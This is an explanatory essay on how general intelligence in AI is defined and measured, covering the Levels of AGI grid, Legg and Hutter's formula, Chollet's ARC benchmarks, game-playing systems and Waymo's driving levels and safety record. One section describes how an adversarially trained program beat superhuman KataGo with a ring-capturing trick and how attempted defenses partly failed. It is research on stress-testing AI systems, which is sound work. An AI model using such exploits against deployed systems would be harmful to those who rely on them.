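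### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues score how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. Their grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns for breadth. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are some of the examples they placed in the grid in September 2023:

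| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
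| 4: Virtuoso (also called Exceptional) | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess program Stockfish | None yet |

Stockfish plays better chess than Deep Blue, so it is a level higher, but it stays in the narrow column because it only plays chess. The ChatGPT of 2023 was in the general column despite being mediocre at most things. Morris and colleagues judged it competent at short essays and simple programs, but only "emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy. That judgment is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch among the achievements of 2026.

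Morris and colleagues put the calculator at Level 0 because it isn't AI, although it beats everyone at arithmetic and would belong beside Stockfish on performance alone. Classifying it by what kind of machine it is fits badly with their own principle of judging systems by what they can do.

A more serious weakness is that the grid has only two columns. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), proposes five levels of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, the levels depend on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. Such a scheme could distinguish a program that plays only chess from one that plays fifty board games, while the grid would probably count both as narrow. But someone still has to decide what counts as one task, such as whether chess is a single task or its openings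 and endgames are two.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided choosing a list of tasks by including every task that a computer could set. They define the intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), where the sum covers every μ in *E*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
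- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and chance may play a part.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, averaged over chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
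- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total score.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, exactly one lands heads half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If a perfect record earns a total reward of 1, this strategy has an expected reward of 0.5.

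Suppose that only three environments exist. One rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", another is the coin game, and the third is chess. The numbers here are invented, and a real program for chess would need far more than ten bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
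| Two coins | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32 + 0, or about 0.128. The chess machine scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the real Deep Blue below a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

The agent starts without knowing the rules of an environment and has to work them out from the rewards. An agent that can't learn will therefore do badly in most environments, however good it is at a few. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter named, has the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that the fair comparison with AIXI is a language model's design and training procedure. Comparing AIXI with a finished model would require giving AIXI the same training data.

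The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Because simple environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will usually score well.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor, which is certainly flawed as a way of deciding which tasks matter. If the simple learner in the example also mastered chess, its score would rise only from 0.128 to 0.129. Looking after an old man at home is much more complicated than chess, so learning to do it would add almost nothing. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score well compared with some learning algorithms. A high score would show that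 an agent was very general, but not that it could do what people do.

The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, the problem that later led Legg to prefer a human standard. If the reference machine had chess built in, describing chess might take only 2 bits. The chess machine would then score 0.25 and beat the learner. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

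Even with a fixed reference machine, nobody can compute the score. Any program that describes an environment puts an upper limit on its complexity, but to be certain that no shorter program would do, you would have to run all the shorter ones. Some of them would run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, so you can't always rule out that a program still running will produce the right description.

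A practical test could avoid this problem by using a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Hutter describe a test related to their measure, the C-Test, that works roughly this way. People or machines taking it must continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, each with a calculated complexity. But the C-Test only tests prediction, whereas the full formula also requires an agent to act.

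### A switchboard with a thousand specialists

Suppose a company connects a thousand narrow systems to a switchboard. One translates Polish, another reads X-rays, another does payroll, and the company believes that together they cover every cognitive task people do. When a request comes in, the switchboard picks a system and passes on its answer. The whole bundle might be general even though no single system in it is.

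If the bundle matched people on every cognitive task, it would be AGI, because the definition doesn't depend on how a system works. Legg and Hutter take the same position on a machine that, like Block's, only looks up stored answers.

The difficulty is covering every task, because people will keep asking for things that aren't on the company's list, however long it is. Legg and Hutter also imagine a machine made of separate programs for number sequences, shape puzzles, verbal analogies and poems. It might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else.

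For example, suppose a tenant writes that water is dripping from her ceiling onto the fuse box, that she is deaf and can't take phone calls, and that she won't pay this month's rent until somebody comes. The bundle has systems for repairs, accessibility and unpaid rent. A sensible reply draws on all three, treating the water as an emergency and leaving the rent for later. A thousand systems can form 499,500 different pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so nobody could write a rule for each combination. The switchboard would have to understand the letter, divide up the work and reconcile the answers, which means it would be doing much of the thinking itself.

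The engineer K. Eric Drexler suggests that a bundle could handle an unfamiliar task by building a new AI service for it. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the usual assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals, and proposed thinking in terms of many AI services. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translating a contract by Friday would be one example. In a later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. These can include services for AI research and development, which could build new ones when needed.

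This would let the bundle learn, but to match people it must also learn roughly as fast as they do. An adult can pick up a new card game in ten minutes. If the bundle needed a week to collect data and train a card-playing service, it would be worse than people at learning card games, however well it eventually played.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Since then, single language models have replaced separate systems for many tasks.

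Some large models are still bundles, with a learned component that sends each piece of text to a few specialized groups of weights. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites these models as evidence that even seemingly general systems work best by specializing internally. If that is right, a system can have specialized parts and still be general. The company's bundle lacks a good enough way to combine its parts and add new ones.

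### Is human intelligence general?

In that paper, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues urge AI researchers to embrace specialization instead of striving for generality. They argue that people aren't general either. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, but they say he isn't good at chess compared with the best programs and only seems good because other people are worse.

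They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimization methods in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose you see the first four digits of a five-digit binary sequence and have to predict the fifth. After 0101, a sensible person predicts 0, but 01010 and 01011 are both possible, so the prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of all 16 possible beginnings, so any rule gets exactly 16 of the 32 possible sequences right.

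The no-free-lunch theorem depends on treating every possible problem as equally likely. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure of intelligence, because they give simple environments more weight. The theorem isn't much of an obstacle to AGI either, since AGI only has to handle the tasks that people already handle.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have practically none for each. But tasks overlap. Someone who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for each book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, but warn that tasks may also compete for a model's capacity, so that learning one worsens performance on another. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse than specialists at each, unless it develops specialized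 parts. That is plausible, but AGI doesn't have to beat the best specialists.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns. This goal is about learning rather than existing skills, and it is very demanding because the system must be able to surpass people at everything they do. It also depends on deciding which tasks outside the human range are useful, which they leave to others.

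When LeCun made a similar argument in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis called brains "extremely general", arguing that with enough time, memory and data they could in principle learn anything computable. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he also acknowledged that the no-free-lunch theorem limits finite systems in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

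With a pencil and enough paper, a person could in principle carry out Stockfish's calculations by hand, but far too slowly for this to help in a chess game. Stockfish can examine more than a million positions a second on an ordinary computer. A person working through one position a minute, without sleeping, would need almost two years to do what it does in that second.

Generality comes in degrees. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that human intelligence isn't universal, since people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs. But people have built machines that let them dive deeper than sperm whales and fly faster than falcons, whereas Deep Blue couldn't play checkers. People are much more general than Deep Blue, even though both fall far short of doing everything. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that "general" is misleading if it suggests no limits at all, but this objection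 to the name doesn't make human-level breadth an incoherent goal.

### Why one scale may mislead

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to place every system on one line from narrow AI through people to superintelligence, even if generality comes in degrees. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

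Suppose one system scores 90 for language and 20 for vision, and another scores 50 for both. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 55 to 50. If vision counts double, the second does, 50 to about 43. The ranking doesn't depend on the weights when one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. But for two broad systems with different strengths, there may be no fact about which is more general.

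Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. An image classifier may recognize objects reliably in a huge range of conditions and then fail on a picture that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Critics often take such errors as proof that the system isn't intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They are equally wary of impressive results, because a high IQ score may be a guide to a person's other abilities but not to a machine's.

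Chilson and Schwitzgebel would abandon the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Most of their argument doesn't defeat the definition of AGI, because the definition doesn't need a single scale. A tester can compare a machine with people one task at a time, and if the machine has to match them on every task, the tester doesn't need to weight the tasks. Weights are needed only if the machine is allowed to fail some tasks, because someone then has to decide which failures are acceptable.

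Their argument does change how to interpret a failure. A system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has failed at something almost everyone can do. Legg's strict rule would disqualify it as AGI for that alone, though it could still be good at a wider range of tasks than any person in history.

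## Game-playing systems: superhuman skill at one kind of task

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero all reached or passed the top human level at chess, but people had to give each program different things first.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's Deep Blue chose chess moves by looking ahead. Suppose White can play move A or move B, Black has two replies to each, and positive ratings favor White. The positions after A rate −5 and +3, and those after B rate +1 and +2. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth +1. White should play B, even though A could lead to the best position. If the program examines B first and then finds the reply to A that rates −5, it can save work by rejecting A without examining the other reply.

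Deep Blue repeated this reasoning many moves ahead. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, report that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. At that rate, it could examine about 23 billion in three minutes, but it could rarely search to the end of the game, so it needed a way to rate unfinished positions. Its evaluation function added up points for about 8,000 features, such as an exposed king or a rook with a clear file in front of it. Engineers chose most of the features and set most of their values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Grandmasters also prepared a book of opening moves.

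### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by imitating moves from human games. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind announced the following year, used no human games and no hand-tuned ratings. Its neural network takes in a position and assigns each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The network also estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

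A search then improves on the first guess. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network on that position and uses the estimate to update the averages of the moves that led there. At each step along the way, it picks the move with the highest value of:

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* controls how much the search explores. If *c* is 1 and *N* is 100, a move with an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 80 tries gets 0.5 + 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.55. A move with an average of 0.3, a probability of 0.3 and 5 tries gets 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/6, or 0.8. The search tries the second move next because having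 had so few tries raises its score above the first move's.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these searches per move and played against itself, starting with random weights. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the actual result and its probabilities came closer to the moves the search had favored. As the network improved, so did the searches, which gave the network better moves to imitate. Training for chess took nine hours and about 44 million games on thousands of specialized chips. AlphaZero then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

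AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search used them to work out the board position after each imagined move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019, learns to predict the effects of moves instead. One part of its network turns what it observes into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible move and produces a new list, along with any immediate reward. A third part estimates from each list which moves are promising and how the game will turn out. Training only requires that the lists lead to accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves, so they don't have to resemble a board.

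This let MuZero learn video games, whose rules are awkward to write down, as well as board games. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess), slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. But it scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

| System | What it could play | What people supplied | What a new game required |
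|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess | Rules, rating features and their values, opening moves, endgame tables | New software and new chips, since its chips generated only chess moves |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each | Rules, a way to encode the board, the result of each game | The new rules and training from scratch: 9 hours for chess, 13 days for Go |
| MuZero | The same three games and 57 Atari games, with a separate network for each | Observations, available moves, rewards, the result of each game | Training from scratch, with up to 20 billion video frames per Atari game |

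"AlphaZero" refers both to a training method and to the networks it produced, which makes it easy to overestimate how general it was. The method works for several games, but the chess network plays only chess. It can't take a Go position as input, because a Go board is a different size. The trained network isn't general in either sense of the word, since it can neither do many tasks nor learn new ones.

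AlphaZero can learn new games if the training procedure counts as part of the system, but someone would still have to write the rules into a simulator and start the training. It would also need far more games to learn than a person does. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play 182,500, less than half a percent of the number AlphaZero needed.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was less skilled than specialist game-playing systems but could do many more kinds of task. A single network, with one set of weights, played Atari games, captioned pictures and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. But it learned most of the tasks by imitating recordings of specialist systems, so researchers had to train those systems first.

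### Why chess seemed to need general intelligence

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

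This was a reasonable guess at the time. Claude Shannon had estimated in 1950 that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so no computer could check them all. People search very few positions and rely on planning, memory and a feel for which positions are promising. They use the same abilities to run a business or write an essay. If a machine had to play chess the way people do, it would probably need those abilities too.

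Chess allowed another method because its rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can work out the exact result of any move with very little computation. A program that judges positions fairly crudely but examines billions of them can beat a player who judges much better but examines only a few. Very few tasks outside board games offer the same conditions as chess, and a manager, for example, can't work out the exact results of a billion possible plans for next year.

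Critics had a good reason to stop treating chess skill as a sign of intelligence in machines, although some people complain that critics stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Hofstadter's view implied that a machine able to beat the world champion would be able to do much else. Deep Blue was better at chess than any person, but it couldn't do much else. Inferring other abilities from skill at chess works tolerably well for people, but it failed for Deep Blue.

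### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying practice. Deep Blue's skill at chess came mostly from knowledge that IBM built in, while AlphaZero's came mostly from the practice DeepMind gave it. Neither system's skill shows how well it would cope with a different task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had.

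In simplified form, his measure is an average, over a range of tasks, of:

generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the situations on the test differ from those the system has met. Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million. The first scores much higher, unless its programmers had given it the winning strategy, which would count as prior knowledge. Chollet's full formula measures all these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so no general method can calculate it, as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

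The definition of AGI doesn't limit how much a system may practice, so Chollet's argument is most useful as a warning that a very high score on a task developers prepared a system for is weak evidence of its skill at tasks they didn't prepare it for.

### How a weak strategy beat superhuman Go programs

Even within a single game, superhuman skill can have surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that builds on AlphaZero's method. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman, but human amateurs could beat the attacker.

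In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human player would notice the threat in time, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until the ring can't be saved. More search helped only somewhat, and KataGo still lost 72% of the games with ten million steps of search per move.

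People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested that defense and two others: repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer. The defenses partly worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version with the added positions, 81% against the repeatedly trained version and 78% against the transformer.

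This comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because nobody has let an attacker play millions of games against one human champion whose memory is wiped after each. Such an attacker might well find human blind spots. But humans do remember their losses, and that is an important difference. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way wouldn't let it happen ten more times. KataGo's weights don't change between games, so it can lose to the same trick repeatedly. Its average results against normal opponents accurately measured how well it played them, but were a poor guide to its worst games.

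### Puzzles that nobody can practice

Testing whether a system can acquire skills, rather than whether its developers have supplied them, requires tasks that the developers could not have seen. Chollet published his first attempt at such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records that language models' scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to just 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles.

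A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Programs in the competition must run offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner got 24% of the puzzles right. The 2026 winner got 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Some of this progress probably also came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. Developers can have a model invent millions of them, solve them and learn from the correct solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colors, yet in its reasoning it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colors for those numbers, so the model's training data had evidently included the color coding.

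ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The instructions tell an AI model that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning by trying things. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing what a door key is for won't help. To make sure that two games differed, the designers checked whether a single program could solve both with at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. The 110 private games, out of 135 in total, are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

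Scores depend on the number of actions, because a program that tries everything at random may eventually win without having understood much. For each level, the test divides a human baseline by the number of actions the AI took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or 25%. If it takes 200, it gets 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, a player who matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck receives 6/15, or 40%.

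The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group, but a typical person couldn't solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

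At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In an earlier preview with only three hidden games, a small network that learned which actions changed the picture had scored 12.58%. It relied mostly on trying many actions to find a winning combination by chance, so its score shows little understanding of the games.

### Why one model has two scores

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, but only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

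The standard and adapted setups differ mainly in memory. These models write private reasoning before they act. The standard setup discards that reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes the model included in its reply. When OpenAI examined its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the setup also dropped the oldest part of a long game's history, and that the model kept having to work out the game again. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes long histories instead of cutting them off. With OpenAI's own version of this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much.

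The table gives results on the games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The last-column figures for the two November models come from ARC Prize's main list, which doesn't label the setup but evidently uses the adapter score where there is one. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2 in his review of the model.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
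| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and slightly behind in the other, so even the ranking depends on the setup. ARC Prize keeps the standard version to treat every company's model alike, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. Chollet told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings could be unfair, but that he accepts this if they report the settings and the cost.

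The adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because the human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. It also contains no hints about the games. Some other setups include strategies that engineers devised after studying a few public games, and these strategies transfer poorly to other games. With one such setup, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

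### What a perfect score leaves open

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that a single trained system can now learn unfamiliar games quickly. MuZero had to be trained separately on each Atari game, using 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play. GPT-6 Astra learned each new game while playing it, with no change to its weights. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that, with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games.

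The model did this partly by writing compact notes in its own shorthand to track objects, rules and the steps of its plan. But it cost much more than the human testers. Its best run came to about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the testers received about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each one they solved.

Chollet's argument about gaining skill through training also applies to skill at learning new games. A company could train a model on huge numbers of invented games that resemble these, and the model might become good only at learning small grid games. The private games make this harder but can't rule it out. Outside teams have already prepared for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that ran offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.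 The system tested its guesses in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training, so a good part of the score reflects the engineers' skill at preparing for this test.

ARC Prize doesn't consider a perfect score proof of AGI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus called the model impressive but wrote that the key unknown was how robustly it could model new environments, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. The history of Go supports his caution about robustness, since KataGo looked unbeatable until someone searched for positions that would defeat it. An average over 55 games can't show how a model would do on games designed to defeat it.

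Success in a game is also clearly defined. The player may have to discover the goal, but the level ends when the player reaches it. Outside games, a system often has to work out what somebody wants from an incomplete request, with no signal when it guesses right. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, is strikingly bad at this.

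## Driving systems: one job in an open world

A taxi ride has almost as clear a goal as a game of chess. The car has to reach an address without hitting anything, breaking the law or making the passenger sick. Driving is harder for a machine than chess because nobody can list in advance everything a car might meet. Every chess position is an arrangement of the same few kinds of piece, but a road may contain a loose mattress, or a man who could be either directing traffic or hailing a taxi.

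### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car goes through four steps many times a second. First it senses its surroundings. Cameras pick up colors and signs, lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar measures speeds and works in fog. Software combines these readings to locate nearby objects, and usually compares the readings with a detailed map to locate the car itself. The system then predicts what other road users may do over the next few seconds and gives each possibility a probability. Next it plans a path, and finally it controls the steering, brakes and motor to follow it.

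Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane and a cyclist is approaching from behind in the next lane. The system estimates a 10% chance of a collision if the car pulls out now. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay, pulling out has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, while waiting five seconds has a penalty of 5, so the car should wait. The system repeats the calculation a fraction of a second later with new readings, and the answer may change if the cyclist has slowed down.

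Engineers used to write many of these scores and rules by hand. Newer systems learn much more from recordings of driving, and some use one large network for sensing, prediction and planning. These systems still have to trade one risk against another, even if nobody can identify the number that determines the trade-off.

AlphaZero could calculate the exact position after any move it considered. A driving system pulling out near a cyclist can't predict the result exactly, because it depends on what the cyclist does, and the cyclist may be reacting to the car. The system also has to notice the cyclist first.

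### Automation levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in a standard called J3016. The levels describe how a person and a system divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
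| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in whenever necessary | Cruise control that also keeps the car in its lane |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, at first for slow traffic on German motorways |
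| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and gets the car to safety if it can't continue | Nothing, in those conditions | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person reasonably could | Nothing | None yet |

These levels don't measure driving skill. A shuttle that drives itself clumsily around one parking lot could be at Level 4, while a far more capable system is at Level 2 if a person has to keep watching the road.

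A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work, which can include places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo runs its self-driving taxis only in certain cities. Until November 2026, it allowed them on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

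Restricting the domain can make a system much safer without making it better at driving. Suppose a company's cars make 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles, 90 of them during the 100,000 miles they drive in snow. If the company keeps its cars out of snow, they make 10 mistakes in the other 900,000 miles. The rate falls from 100 to about 11 per million miles with the same software.

Waymo did something similar for floods. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). On faster roads, a car might slow down for standing water but then drive into it. As an interim remedy, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in a letter, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps so that the cars would encounter less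 standing water, which did not require them to understand it any better.

A company can't use this method to reach Level 5. SAE requires a Level 5 system to drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. The system doesn't have to drive through blizzards or floods that would stop a human driver too. Like the standard for AGI, this one is based on human ability, but it covers only a single job.

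### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo (2026) estimates the difference at 841 crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance, compared with about 185 for Waymo's cars. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

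The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, as Waymo (2026) explains in an earlier edition of the analysis. This is sensible, because judging fault would give the company room to excuse its own cars.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers, which means roughly three crashes instead of about 58. A large reduction is very likely, but with so few crashes, a few more would noticeably change the percentage. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison, since American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million.

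Human crash rates on ordinary streets may also be a poor guide to freeways, and in the March 2026 edition Waymo used benchmarks for surface streets only. A driverless taxi company can suspend service during a storm, while the human figures presumably include people who drove through it.

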